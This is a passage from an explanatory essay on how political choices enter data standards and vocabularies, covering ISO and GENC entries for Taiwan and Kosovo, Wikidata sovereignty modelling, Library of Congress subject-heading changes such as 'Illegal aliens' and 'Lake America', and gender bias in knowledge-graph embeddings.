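It's hard to trace "Province of China" to its original source. The campaign blog Taiwan Matters (2010) points out that the UN's bulletin of names doesn't list Taiwan. Since the UN's statistical list draws on the bulletin and "other UN sources", the blog concludes that the wording came from those other sources. The blog is partisan, but its reasoning fits ISO's own account of where names come from. A user who wants to know who decided that Taiwan is a province can trace the wording from ISO to the UN's statisticians, but they don't name these other sources.

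Taiwan has few ways to contest the entry. It was a founding member of ISO in 1947 but lost its membership in 1953 over unpaid fees. It later sued ISO in Switzerland, asking to be listed as "Republic of China (Taiwan)". According to the law firm TIPLO, a Geneva court allowed the case to proceed in September 2008 because it found that Taiwan had all the elements of statehood. Switzerland's highest court dismissed the case in 2010, ruling that the dispute was political and outside the civil courts' jurisdiction.

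### How the names spread

A developer who copies the ISO table gets the names along with the codes. A terminology list from the European Union Agency for Railways has "Taiwan (Province of China)" under TW and cites ISO 3166 as the source. The bug report *iso-codes package contains wrong official name for Taiwan* objects to the same wording in a software package that other programs use to look up country names, on the grounds that no country would officially call itself a province of another.

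Organisations that keep the wording often defend it as neutral. RIPE NCC allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Lin's *RIPE NCC responds to the Taipei Representative Office's complaint* reports that when Taiwan's representative complained about the membership directory, RIPE NCC answered that it followed an international standard to stay impartial. Volunteers who develop the operating system Arch Linux took a similar position in 2012. In the discussion *Country Name (ISO-3116) Issues*, one wrote that they "do not want to make political decisions at all", because an exception for Taiwan would oblige them to consider harder cases later.

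That is a reasonable worry for a small project with no expertise in international law. But adopting the list still brings politics into the software, because it hands the decision to the UN, where China has a veto over new members and Taiwan has no seat. China's government would say this is right, since the UN is where states settle such questions. People in Taiwan who object to the label are unlikely to see it as neutral.

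Many of those who display the label have probably never made a decision about it. Chng (2025), a critic of the wording, writes that companies are often surprised to learn of the problem and quick to correct it. The correction is technically easy. ISO says its standard does not define country names, so a developer can keep the code TW, which banks and airlines need, and take the name from another source. Plain "Taiwan" would satisfy many users in Taiwan, but Beijing would still object if the menu's heading were "Country".

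Kosovo has the opposite problem because it has no official ISO code. ISO reserves some codes for users to define themselves, including XAA to XZZ, but warns that one organisation's choices may not match another's. The Council of the European Union uses XKX for Kosovo "for practical reasons", as it explains in a footnote. Kosovo's passports use RKS, so a program that compares passport records with EU figures needs an extra rule to match the two codes. Kosovo also has no internet domain of its own because it lacks a two-letter ISO code.

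In a second footnote on its page, the Council states that the name "Kosovo" is without prejudice to positions on its status. Five of the EU's 27 members do not recognise Kosovo, and the note allows all 27 to use the same table.

### The American list

The US government has its own standard, Geopolitical Entities, Names, and Codes (GENC), which federal agencies use to exchange data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs the GENC registry. The standard adapts ISO 3166 to US policy on recognition and uses names approved by the US Board on Geographic Names.

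GENC doesn't place Taiwan under any other entity. It uses only the name "Taiwan", not "Republic of China", the name in Taiwan's constitution. The philosophers Limbaugh and Beverley conclude in *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* that the entry implies that Taiwan is independent without endorsing Taiwan's own account of what it is.

The missing link in the GENC entry can mean that Taiwan belongs to no other state, or that the people who maintain the list have declined to say. The second reading fits US policy, which acknowledges China's claim to Taiwan without endorsing it. Either way, China would consider the GENC entry incomplete, while Taiwan considers the ISO entry false, although both entries use the code TW.

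### "State with limited recognition"

Wikidata has no maintenance agency to settle such questions, so its editors have to agree on a class for each item. They can put an item in several classes, and one of those available is "state with limited recognition". It looks like a good compromise, because supporters and opponents of Kosovo's independence both accept that its recognition is limited. But a query for sovereign states still has to include Kosovo or leave it out, and small details of the data determine which:

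| How editors record the place | Query for "sovereign state" and its subclasses |
|---|---|
| Only as "state with limited recognition", with that class under "sovereign state" | returned |
| Only as "state with limited recognition", with that class elsewhere | missing |
| In both classes, with equal rank | returned |
| In both classes, with only "state with limited recognition" preferred | missing from simple queries, if that class is elsewhere |

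The first two rows repeat the problem of "transgender female" and "female". The problem in the last row is harder to notice, because someone reading Kosovo's item would see "sovereign state", but a program using the default query would not return Kosovo.

A similar change went unnoticed for years in OpenHistoricalMap, a volunteer-edited map of the past. A contributor explains in the forum thread *Kosovo place tag needs changing* that Kosovo was originally tagged as a country, but somebody changed it to a region. There was probably no discussion at the time. The contributor proposed making it a country again, based on who controls it, and adding a tag for the countries that disagree.

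Even when a place's class is worded cautiously, other statements in its entry can imply a position on its status. GPTKB's *Kosovo* entry, generated from a language model's output, makes Kosovo an instance of "partially recognized state" but also lists Serbia among the places that border it. This implies that Kosovo is outside Serbia, while Serbia's government considers it a Serbian province. Anyone who wanted the entry to be even-handed would have to check its borders, capital and independence date as well as its class.

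### Sovereignty as a role

Limbaugh and Beverley propose a way to store such disputes without deciding them first. They presented the paper in October 2024 at a conference on semantic technology for intelligence and defence, and the proceedings appeared in March 2026. They object that databases usually treat sovereignty as a built-in feature that a state either has or lacks. Unlike area or population, sovereignty cannot be measured, so better data would not show which database was right.

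They instead describe sovereignty as a role that a state can gain or lose. The role gives a state powers it would not otherwise have, such as the power to promote its people's self-determination, meaning their right to decide their own political future.

Limbaugh and Beverley give the role three features: enough authority at home, enough independence from outsiders, and recognition. The first two concern what ought to be the case. Ukraine is sovereign because other states should not interfere in its affairs, even though Russia does, just as a person who is too weak to fight still has a right to self-defence. But a state can lose the justification for its sovereignty if it violates human rights on a wide scale, much as parents can lose their authority over a child they endanger.

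Recognition can be reflexive, when a state recognises itself, bilateral, when another state recognises it, or multilateral, when a body such as the UN does. Reflexive recognition is the minimum. According to the paper, an island people who had governed themselves for thousands of years without outside contact could still qualify as a state if they recognised themselves as sovereign.

Two rules connect the role to the records:

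```
SOV   If state S bears the sovereign role,
      then some state S1 recognises the sovereignty of S.

REC   If S1 recognises the sovereignty of S,
      then S1 has publicly documented and declared it.
```

Paraguay endorses Taiwan's sovereignty, China denies it, and GENC leaves it unclear. If a database records every source's assertion as true, it will contain both "Taiwan is sovereign" and "Taiwan is not sovereign". In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so users can no longer trust the results of a program that reasons over the data.

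The proposal drops that rule and stores who said what. The paper works through the claims of Taiwan and China, and Paraguay's fits in the same way:

```
Taiwan      recognises the sovereignty of    Taiwan
Paraguay    recognises the sovereignty of    Taiwan
China       denies the sovereignty of        Taiwan
```

All three records can be true at once, just as it can be true that one witness says the light was green and another says it was red. Officials in Beijing and Taipei could both accept them. The rules add no contradiction because they run in only one direction. A program may infer from "Taiwan is sovereign" that some state recognises it, but it may not infer from "Paraguay recognises Taiwan" that Taiwan is sovereign, or from China's denial that it isn't.

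The records are also easy to keep up to date. In September 2026 the leaders of Paraguay, Eswatini and Palau called for Taiwan's inclusion in the UN, according to Focus Taiwan's *Paraguay, Eswatini, Palau advocate for Taiwan's inclusion in UN* (2026). An editor could attach those speeches to the relevant records as evidence. If Paraguay switched recognition to Beijing, as Honduras did in 2023, the editor would only need to add an end date to one record.

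In *Exploring Geopolitical Realities through Taxonomies* (2019), Cheng and Ludäscher used logic to align whole classifications that place Taiwan differently, to show the assumptions behind each. Their method suits someone comparing two finished lists, while Limbaugh and Beverley's addresses the claims that a list-maker would start from.

### Whose recognition counts

In the Taiwan example, the user looks at the claims and makes the final decision about whether to record Taiwan as sovereign. Beverley and Limbaugh (2025) acknowledged this limit in a preprint of the paper, which aimed to "merely reveal" a strategy for handling contradictory data. But the method also requires several earlier judgments.

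One difficulty is that SOV requires the recognition to come from a state. Taiwan's recognition of itself therefore counts only if the database already treats Taiwan as a state, which is close to the question in dispute. The example avoids this difficulty by using the wider term "geopolitical entities". But if any such entity can supply the recognition, Donetsk could have satisfied SOV in 2014 by recognising itself.

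Deciding what counts as an act of recognition can also be difficult. Kosovo's government says that 120 countries recognise it, while Serbia's says 84, because Serbia counts many withdrawals that Kosovo rejects. REC resolves some of these cases by counting only a state's own public declaration. In January 2023, Serbia's president announced that the Maldives had withdrawn its recognition, which the Maldives denied that May. Under REC, Serbia's announcement has no effect.

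Liberia is a harder case because its foreign ministry issued two statements that are difficult to reconcile. In June 2018 it sent a note annulling Liberia's recognition of Kosovo. Days later it published a denial that it had revoked "diplomatic relations", which are not the same as recognition. Both documents are public and come from Liberia's government, so somebody has to interpret them. *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition* observes that withdrawing recognition has become a tool in disputes over sovereignty, so the problem is likely to recur. REC has no counterpart for denials or withdrawals, although the paper recommends recording when each claim was made.

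Limbaugh and Beverley hold that some recognitions count for more than others and that the UN's matters most at present. They want the records to show a claim's practical significance, and they conclude that Taiwan's sovereignty is of "little consequence" without the UN's support. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the number or prestige of a place's supporters is a poor guide to how it functions. Taiwan holds elections, commands an army and issues passports that most countries accept for travel, while 157 states recognize Palestine, which has far less control over its territory. Lack of recognition still does Taiwan real harm.

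Finally, some users need a plain list. They can derive one from the records by setting a threshold:

| Rule for the list | Taiwan | Kosovo | Palestine |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one UN member recognises it | in | in | in |
| More than half do (97) | out | in | in |
| At least two-thirds do (129) | out | out | in |
| All the others do | out | out | out |

The records contain no basis for choosing one row over another. By Serbia's count, Kosovo would fail the second rule as well. The strictest rule would also remove Cyprus, which Turkey does not recognise, and China, because governments that have formal relations with Taipei have none with Beijing.

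The proposal does offer a list with a stated rule behind it. Someone who disagrees with the result can see which recognitions it rests on, choose another threshold and run the query again, which isn't possible with a bare "instance of: sovereign state". It would take considerable work, since editors would have to find and date thousands of declarations to replace about 200 simple statements.

Many programs that use a list of countries don't need a list of sovereign states. A shop's delivery form needs the places a courier delivers to, and a weather service needs the places it has forecasts for. Both can list Taiwan, Kosovo and Palestine under a heading such as "Country or territory" without anyone deciding how many states must recognize a place for it to count as a country.

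## Library of Congress headings: "Illegal aliens", "Gulf of America" and "Lake America"

Developers who copy ISO's country names leave the choice of names to the UN. Similarly, a cataloguer who adds a book on migration or freshwater fish usually takes its subject terms from the Library of Congress Subject Headings, a controlled vocabulary that the Library of Congress maintains mainly for its own needs. Thousands of libraries around the world use these headings, but the Library alone decides which ones exist and how to word them. Since 2016, American politicians have influenced some of those decisions in two different ways.

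### One record, thousands of catalogues

Subject headings exist because authors use different words for the same thing. If one title mentions cars and another mentions motor vehicles, a cataloguer can give both books the heading "Automobiles", and a reader who finds the heading finds both. Each heading has its own record. In simplified form, this was the one for Lake Ontario until September 2026:

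```
Record number    85094825
Heading          Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)
Used for         Lac des Iroquois; Skanadario; Oswego
Broader terms    Great Lakes (North America); Lakes--Ontario;
                 Lakes--New York (State)
```

The "used for" line lists other names for the lake. If a catalogue's software uses that line, someone who types "Lac des Iroquois" will find the right books. The broader terms place the heading in a hierarchy, much as "subclass of" does in Wikidata.

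*Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Library of Congress adds headings. Librarians elsewhere can propose one, but they have to show literary warrant, which normally means a published work that needs the heading. The Library's staff put the proposal on a monthly "tentative list", take public comments, and then approve it, reject it or send it back for more work.

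When the Library renames a heading, it edits the record once. Other libraries receive the new wording through shared cataloguing systems and commercial suppliers, often automatically, so many adopt a change without deciding to. The Library has also published the headings as linked data since 2009. Each record has its own web address, so a program can store the record number and fetch the current wording when needed.

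Wikidata links to the records through its "Library of Congress authority ID" property (P244). Rameau, the subject vocabulary of the French national library, also links to many of them. Renaming a heading doesn't break these links, because the record number normally stays the same. It doesn't change Wikidata's own label either, since Wikidata's editors choose that separately. But a program that follows a link to look up a name will get the new one.

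### "Illegal aliens"

The Library introduced the heading "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and changed it to "Illegal aliens" in 1993. In 2014, students at Dartmouth College who campaigned for immigrants' rights came across the heading while doing research and asked the Library to replace it. Rojas writes in *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* that the campaign made little progress until the American Library Association took it up.

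In March 2016 the Library announced that it would replace the heading "Aliens" with "Noncitizens", and "Illegal aliens" with two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". Staff would have to revise about 6,900 catalogue records.

On 13 April, Representative Diane Black of Tennessee introduced a bill to bar the Library from making the changes, with 20 co-sponsors, all Republicans. Four days later, as C&RL News' *Administrative action lands Library of Congress in “immigration” imbroglio* recounts, the House subcommittee that handles the Library's budget adopted a report in which it instructed the Library to "maintain certain subject headings that reflect terminology used in title 8", the part of the US Code that deals with immigration. The instruction was not a law, but the Library could hardly ignore it.

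The presidents of the American Library Association and its cataloguing division wrote to the full committee on 28 April, asking it to remove the instruction. They argued that the Library had followed a rigorous and open process, and that headings should follow changes in published usage. The Associated Press, for example, had stopped using "illegal alien". They also argued that "illegal" and "alien" had become pejorative when applied to people, so professional standards supported the change and perhaps required it.

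The bill's only stated reason was its title, the "Stopping Partisan Policy at the Library of Congress Act". The Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants less immigration, supported it and called the Library's plan a "blatant capitulation to political correctness". There is a stronger case for keeping the terms of federal law. Title 8 defines an alien as any person who is not a citizen or national of the United States, and uses "illegal alien" in a few places. The Library primarily serves Congress, whose members can reasonably expect to find material on a law under the words of that law. If a public institution drops a legal term because campaigners find it offensive, people on the other side of the immigration debate will also suspect it of taking sides.

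That case is strongest for books on American immigration law and much weaker for other works the heading had to cover, such as a novel about farm workers or a study of Indonesian migrants in Malaysia. The librarians' evidence was also limited, because one news agency's style guide is only partial evidence of usage, and many politicians and newspapers still used the phrase in 2016.

The Library put its plan on hold for more than five years. On 12 November 2021 it replaced the two old headings with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". This was a compromise, because a committee of the American Library Association had recommended "Undocumented immigrants", and the Library's own 2016 plan had avoided the word "illegal".

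Librarians disagreed about the result. The Association's president, Patty Wong, called the old headings "outdated and dehumanizing" and welcomed the new ones, according to NISO's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021). Other librarians, cited by Bailund and colleagues, objected that "illegal" still made libraries complicit in treating undocumented immigrants as criminals, which they called legally inaccurate. Entering the United States without permission is a crime, but being there without legal status is in itself usually a civil offence. For people who wanted the headings to use the language of federal law, the change kept "illegal" but removed "alien", the word that title 8 defines.

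The compromise applied "illegal" to an act instead of a person, which met part of the students' objection. But it left the vocabulary without a heading for immigrants without legal status. For example, a library might have a memoir by a student who grew up in Texas without legal status and a survey of what engineers on work visas think about border policy. Both could reasonably have the headings "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", so a search combining those headings would return both books. Either "Illegal aliens" or "Undocumented immigrants" would have applied only to the memoir.

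### A rule about neutral terms

The dispute also affected the Library's general rules. Congress passed a statute requiring transparency in how the Library approves headings. In 2017 the Library issued an instruction, H 204, that proposals should use "neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology", but it did not define "neutral" or "unbiased".

Bailund and colleagues reviewed the Library's published reasons for rejecting headings between July 2005 and December 2024. In 2024, a group of cataloguers proposed the heading "White flight" for the movement of white residents out of areas where Black families were buying homes. They cited a history book with that title and three reference works. The Library rejected the proposal, saying that it had no pattern of headings combining migration with the social reasons for it, and that starting one would go against its preference for neutral terms. Librarians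 answered that the Library already had "Amenity migration", for people who move to places with attractive surroundings.

Bailund and colleagues argue that the rule hides racism by keeping names for it out of the catalogue. The Library's caution has some basis, because "white flight" explains why people moved as well as recording that they did, and a cataloguer who applies it to a general book on suburbs accepts that explanation. This is hardly a problem for a book about white flight, since a heading can name a book's subject without endorsing its argument.

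Congress is not the only source of the Library's preference for neutrality. In 2008, nine years before the instruction, the Library rejected "Water scarcity" because the term required a judgment about how much water was enough. The study concentrates on rejections, so it cannot show how often the Library accepts contested terms. The Library did accept "White privilege (Social structure)" in 2022, after rejecting "White privilege" twice.

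In one of the study's examples, from November 2024, the Library listed a proposal to change "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" to "Gender-critical feminism". Many people who hold these views prefer the second name and consider the first a slur, while their critics regard the second as a euphemism. More than 300 people emailed to demand that the Library reject the change, and it did, citing their emails. The number of emails may reflect how well a group has organised more than which name is right, but the emails evidently affected the decision. Three months later, the Library gave librarians far less opportunity to comment on a much better-known name.

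### The Gulf of America and Mount McKinley

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14172, which directed officials to rename the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America and Denali, the highest mountain in North America, as Mount McKinley. The order applied to the Geographic Names Information System, the federal database of place names. The US Board on Geographic Names oversees these names under a 1947 law meant to keep usage uniform across the federal government.

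The order did not mention the Library's headings, but it still affected them, because the Library of Congress tells cataloguers that names of places in the United States must follow the form in the federal database. Fox (2026), a working cataloguer, has followed the consequences in *Library of Congress* and in an earlier post on the same blog. Fox was not surprised that the Library followed the Board, because that was its standard practice, but was surprised by how fast it moved.

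The Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH 2* (2025) is dated 13 February and asks for comments by 18 February. According to Fox, the Library did not tell anyone about the list until the morning of the 18th, so cataloguers had less than a day to respond, and those in earlier time zones had no real opportunity. The usual period is three weeks. The changes took effect on 14 March, according to Code4Lib's *On Searching for Library Standards that Align with Library Values* (2026).

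The list covered 45 records, but only 20 of them were renamed headings. Most of the rest needed new links or notes because they referred to the gulf:

| Record | Change |
|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico | Becomes "America, Gulf of" |
| Bay of Campeche (Mexico) | Now falls under "America, Gulf of" |
| Gulf States | Note now describes states that border on the Gulf of America |
| Second World War campaigns in the gulf | Heading now ends in "America, Gulf of" |
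| BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | Gains the alternative name "Gulf of America Oil Spill, 2010" |

Stephen's Lighthouse's *And this is what it can look like* reprints an objection from the American Library Association's Subject Analysis Committee. The committee argued that the change lacked literary warrant, since the name "Gulf of America" was less than a month old and "Gulf of Mexico" had been in use for centuries. It also pointed out that the Library's interim guidelines on Indigenous headings call for consulting the people concerned and using the name they prefer. Alaska Native communities had used the name Denali for centuries and, according to news reports the committee cited, opposed changing it.

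The committee also objected that the Library applied the new name to the whole gulf, whereas the executive order renamed only the US continental shelf area, out to the maritime boundary with Mexico and Cuba. This objection holds whatever one thinks of the name. The Library's hierarchy now places the Bay of Campeche in the Gulf of America, although the bay lies entirely on the Mexican side, outside the area the order defined. A separate heading for the American waters would have fitted the order better, but it would have taken much more work, because somebody would have had to decide which heading each existing book needed.

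The committee also cited the Bight of Biafra as evidence that the Library does not normally follow political renamings. Nigeria renamed it the Bight of Bonny in the 1970s, after its civil war with the breakaway state of Biafra, but the Library still uses "Biafra, Bight of".

The head of the division responsible for headings replied that the Library "defers to the United States Board on Geographic Names" and referred cataloguers to its instruction on place names, H 690. On 19 February, Joyce (2025) told the committee's online forum in *SAC response to LCSH Tentative List 2412a, Gulf of Mexico, Mount Denali* that the Library's response meant the changes would go ahead.

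That reply overstated the rule. As the Columbia University cataloguer Matthew Haugen pointed out, H 690 makes the Board's name the preferred one, except for places in New Zealand, but adds that cataloguers "should also consult other standard authorities". The Library also departs from the Board's names, for example by using "Great Britain" where the Board uses "United Kingdom". The Library therefore seems to have had some discretion over the name of the gulf, which the United States shares with Mexico and Cuba. It had less over the name of a mountain in Alaska, because its guidance on places within the United States is stricter.

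Some organisations decide whether to adopt a new name by whether the place lies wholly within the country that renamed it. The Canadian Press (2026) describes a news agency's guidance that accepts "Mount McKinley" because the mountain is wholly within the United States, where the president has authority over federal names. The agency still writes "Gulf of Mexico" because the gulf has a shared border.

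There is a good argument for following the Board. It spares cataloguers from having to judge every renaming, and it keeps the names in the Library's catalogue the same as those on federal maps. Trump was also not the first president whose administration ordered such changes. Wisconsin Geospatial News notes that the Obama administration replaced Mount McKinley with Denali, and that an interior secretary later ordered the removal of a derogatory word for Indigenous women from hundreds of place names. The Library would have no consistent rule if it followed the Board only when its staff liked the new name.

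But the rule was easier to defend when the Board had weighed the evidence itself. *Principles, Policies, and Procedures* (Orth and Payne, 2003) describes present-day local usage as one of the Board's primary principles. Denali met that test because Alaska's state government had been asking for the name since 1975, whereas "Gulf of America" had almost no local usage.

### Lake America

The third case began on 27 August 2026, when Trump ordered officials to rename Lake Ontario as "Lake America". *Trump signs order renaming Lake Ontario as 'Lake America'* (Price and Weissert, 2026) placed the order in the context of his trade war with Canada. The official text, *Honoring the American History of the Great Lakes and Renaming Lake Ontario* (Federal Register, 2026), gives other reasons: the United States supplies nine of the eleven icebreakers on the Great Lakes, has spent nearly $4 billion in a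 decade on protecting the lakes, and has the deepest part of Lake Ontario on its side of the border.

Trump gave the Interior Department 30 days, but the interior secretary signed an order the same day, the Department of the Interior's *Lake America* (2026), telling the Board to act at once. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA updates Lake Ontario to Lake America in official Geographic Names Server* (2026) confirms that by 29 August the new name was also in a second federal database, which holds the names of foreign places. On the same day, Google explained in *How the GNIS Lake Ontario/Lake America name change in the U.S.* (2026) how the change would appear on its maps.

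The Library was almost as quick. According to Fox, it scheduled the proposal on 3 September, announced on 4 September that there would be no comment period, and approved the new heading on 11 September. Sanford Berman, a librarian who had campaigned against biased headings for decades, had already sent the Library a letter that began "DON'T DO IT" and was dated the day after the executive order.

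The announcement, the Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2* (2026), cites the 1947 law as its authority and quotes a passage about standardising names "among the Federal departments". That passage may explain why a federal library would adopt the Board's name, but it has no obvious bearing on whether to accept comments. The Library may have thought that comments could not change the outcome, but they could still have caught mistakes, which is one purpose of the comment period. The ordinary list for the same month, *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH* (2026), accepted comments until 21 September.

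The Library renamed three headings, for the lake, its region and its watershed. It also changed the link for the Golden Horseshoe, the densely populated part of Canada around Toronto, which now falls under "America, Lake, Region". The Library made the same change in the classification that libraries use to arrange books on shelves. In *Tentative Monthly List 09a* (2026), the class for the Canadian side of the lake becomes "America, Lake, region, Ont.", and a note on the War of 1812 lists Lake America among the places where the armies fought in 1813. The shelf codes stay the same, so books about the Canadian shore keep the number F1059.O6, whose O comes from "Ontario".

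Trump ordered officials to remove all references to Lake Ontario from the federal database, but the Library's record still includes "Ontario, Lake" as a former heading, next to the French and Indigenous names. A catalogue that uses these cross-references will take a reader from the old name to the books, while one without them may return nothing for the old heading.

The new heading is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 intervention, when members of a House subcommittee told the Library to keep the terms of federal law. Tangle points out that Congress uses "Lake Ontario" in several laws, so that principle would favour the old name. A supporter of the change could answer that those laws only mention the lake in passing, while the 1947 law gives the Board authority over names. But this still means choosing which federal law to follow, and the Library did not explain its choice.

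### An instruction and a standing rule

The three cases differ in how political pressure reached the vocabulary:

| | "Illegal aliens" | Gulf of America and Mount McKinley | Lake America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the outcome | Members of Congress | The president | The president |
| How it reached the Library | A bill and a committee instruction about specific headings | A change to the federal database, which the Library follows | The same |
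| Effect | Delayed a change the Library had already announced | Renamed 20 headings | Renamed three headings |
| Time | More than five years | 24 days from notice to change | Eight days |

Members of Congress had to act openly to keep "Illegal aliens". They sponsored a bill, and the subcommittee published its instruction, so librarians knew whom to write to and what to argue against. Renaming the gulf and the lake took only an executive order about a database, because the Library had already decided to follow that database. The Library is part of the legislative branch, so it was not among the executive agencies covered by the order on Lake Ontario.

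Fox calls the Library's conduct in 2025 "anticipatory obedience", the historian Timothy Snyder's term for doing what a ruler wants before being told to, but acknowledges that members of Congress may have given private instructions. In 2026 Fox suggested that the Library presumably feared retribution. This is plausible, especially since Trump had dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, in May 2025. But fear isn't needed to explain the choice of names, because the Library was following the Board, as it had for years. Its haste is harder to explain, because nothing in the instruction on place names, as Haugen and Fox quote it, required the Library to shorten or abolish the comment period.

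Part of the difference in speed is technical. Changing "Ontario, Lake" to "America, Lake" is a one-for-one swap that software can make in every record at once. When one heading becomes two, as with "Illegal aliens", a person may have to check what each book is about. In 2020 the Library rejected a proposal to change "Juvenile delinquents" to "Juvenile prisoners" partly because re-examining all the existing records would be "practically impossible". The work of checking records can't account for the five-year delay over "Illegal aliens", because the Library already knew about the 6,900 records when it announced that change in March 2016.

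By delegating decisions about names to the Board, the Library also depends on how the Board makes them. The Library has a seat on the Board, as do several government departments, but this gave it little influence once the interior secretary had told the Board what to decide. The Library could have kept its general rule and made an exception for names that the Board is ordered to adopt. It would then have had to explain why the exception did not apply to Denali, which the Obama administration had also adopted by order.

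### What a library can do on its own

No library has to use the new headings. Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026) reprints the national library's announcement of 25 September 2026 that it had created its own heading for the lake, with the same wording as the old American one. The library's staff stopped assigning "America, Lake". To justify the decision, the library cited Canadian usage and the lake's location, which it described as largely within Canada. According to Trump's order, most of the lake's water is in the United States. Both descriptions may be roughly right, because a little over half of the surface is Canadian but the deepest part is American.

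Canadian libraries can download the alternative heading for free instead of each writing their own, but they still have to replace the American heading whenever they import a record that uses it. In a catalogue that combines records from both countries, a reader who clicks on "Ontario, Lake" will see only some of the books about the lake, unless the software treats the two headings as equivalent.

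The day after Trump's order, John Mark Ockerbloom announced on the blog Everybody's Libraries that the Online Books Page, a large catalogue of free books that he runs, would keep "Lake Ontario". He considered whether readers can find books, whether a name respects the people it concerns, and whether the catalogue matches those of other libraries. Only the last consideration favoured "Lake America", since few people would search for that name and the people who live around the lake had not asked for it.

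Matching other catalogues also mattered less to Ockerbloom than it once would have, because his software already converted between local and Library of Congress headings, so a reader could still move from his catalogue to a search in another one. He also noted that skipping a few revisions is easier for a library than maintaining terms of its own, because the software only has to go on using the old headings. A library could do the same for the gulf, although it would need to keep 19 old headings instead of three.

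Most libraries do not have a programmer who writes their catalogue software. When the University of Texas Libraries replaced "Illegal aliens" locally, the librarian who suggested the change worked with a colleague who had the technical knowledge (Price, 2021, *University of Texas Libraries Joins the Change the Subject Movement*). Shared tools can reduce the work involved. In June 2023, OCLC, the cooperative that runs the shared catalogue WorldCat, held a session on using locally defined subjects in its search service to reduce harm from headings quickly. At the same meeting, Kanalley (2023, *U.S. Board on Geographic Names*) explained how the Board approves names.

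A library catalogue could also show both names, since the former heading is already in the Library's record. The map publisher Rand McNally (2026) follows the Board but prints a place's previous name in parentheses below the new one where there is room. Readers would recognise the lake, and the underlying heading would still match other catalogues. Showing both names would not satisfy people who object to displaying "Lake America" at all.

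A more drastic option is to use a different vocabulary. Code4Lib lists a talk about a small library that considered the Getty's Art and Architecture Thesaurus, Homosaurus and Wikidata as alternatives. The first two cover particular fields, so they could replace only some of the Library of Congress headings. Wikidata covers almost everything, but a library that used its terms would depend on Wikidata's editors instead for decisions like those on "sex or gender" and statehood.

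All these options take time or skill, and the libraries with the least of either are the most likely to accept headings as supplied. The Subject Analysis Committee made this point about small libraries in 2025, and Fox adds that the Library's decision shifted the work of reflecting common usage onto every library that uses its headings. A village library in Ontario that buys ready-made records from an American supplier may therefore list its books on the local shoreline under "America, Lake", even if none of its staff or borrowers has ever used the name.

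## Experiments on models trained on knowledge graphs

A machine-learning model trained on a knowledge graph turns items and properties into long lists of numbers. A reader can see and object to a catalogue heading such as "America, Lake", but nobody can tell from reading these numbers how a category has affected the results, so researchers have to measure the effect by experiment. Most of their experiments concern gender and occupation in Wikidata.

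### How a model learns from a graph

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item or property in a knowledge graph. Programs use embeddings to predict statements missing from the graph (link prediction), recommend products and answer questions.

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced one of the simplest methods, TransE, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-Relational Data* (2013). TransE treats a property as a step from one point to another. The vector for a person plus the vector for a property should land near the vector for the right value. Real embeddings often have 100 or 200 numbers, but two are enough for an invented example:

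```
person                   (2, 1)
occupation               (1, 3)
person + occupation      (3, 4)

engineer                 (3, 5)    distance from (3, 4): 1
nurse                    (6, 0)    distance from (3, 4): 5
```

The model would guess that this person is an engineer.

Training starts with a vector of random numbers for each item. The program takes a recorded statement, such as "Marie Curie, occupation, physicist", and makes false ones by swapping in a random item, as in "Marie Curie, occupation, jockey". It adjusts the vectors slightly so that the recorded statement scores better than the false ones, and repeats this for millions of statements. Each item has only one vector, which has to fit all its statements. If most engineers in the graph are men, the vector for "engineer" therefore tends to end up in the direction of "male", even though no statement connects the two.

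The program also treats a swapped statement as false when it is true but unrecorded. Suppose it swaps a Black novelist whose item has no ethnicity statement into "ethnic group, African American". Training then pushes the novelist's vector away from the correct answer. The effect on any one person is probably small, but training has treated missing data as weak evidence against a true statement.

### Nudging a person towards "male"

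The first study of social bias in these embeddings was *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019), by a team at Amazon Alexa. The team first compared a model's scores for Barack and Michelle Obama on each occupation. "Supervillain" ranked among the most male occupations and "military commander" among the most female, although Wikidata had 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. Comparing Donald and Melania Trump gave very different lists. These comparisons were mostly noise because two people differ in far more than gender.

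The team's solution was to change one person's embedding slightly and see what happened to the scores. In the example above, suppose that "male" is (1, 4) and "female" is (3, 2). The method then works like this:

1. Score each occupation for the person. The team used the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results. Engineer scores 3×3 + 4×5 = 29 and nurse scores 18.
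2. Find the change to the person's vector that most raises the score for "male" relative to "female". Here it is "male" minus "female", or (−2, 2).
3. Take a small step that way. A tenth of the change moves the person from (2, 1) to (1.8, 1.2).
4. Score the occupations again. Engineer rises by 0.4 to 29.4, and nurse falls by 1.2 to 16.8.
5. Average the changes over everyone in the graph and rank the occupations.

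In symbols, with *g* for the score, *e* for the person's embedding and α for the size of the step:

```
e′ = e + α · d/de [ g(e, gender, male) − g(e, gender, female) ]

bias(p) = average over people of [ g(e′, occupation, p) − g(e, occupation, p) ]
```

With this version of TransE, the last step makes no difference because every person's vector moves by α(male − female), which changes an occupation's score by the same amount for everyone. The metric therefore measures only how far the occupation's vector points from "female" towards "male".

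Fisher and colleagues applied the method to Wikidata and to FB3M, a dataset drawn from Freebase. On FB3M they also used ComplEx, a method based on complex numbers that was too expensive to run on all of Wikidata. They tested gender, ethnicity, religion and nationality, comparing two values at a time. These are some of the gender results for Wikidata:

| Occupation | Leans towards | Score | Men | Women |
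|---|---|---|---|---|
| military commander | male | 0.128 | 1,077 | 0 |
| banker | male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
| engineer | male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| priest | male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
| nun | female | 0.174 | 8 | 1,754 |
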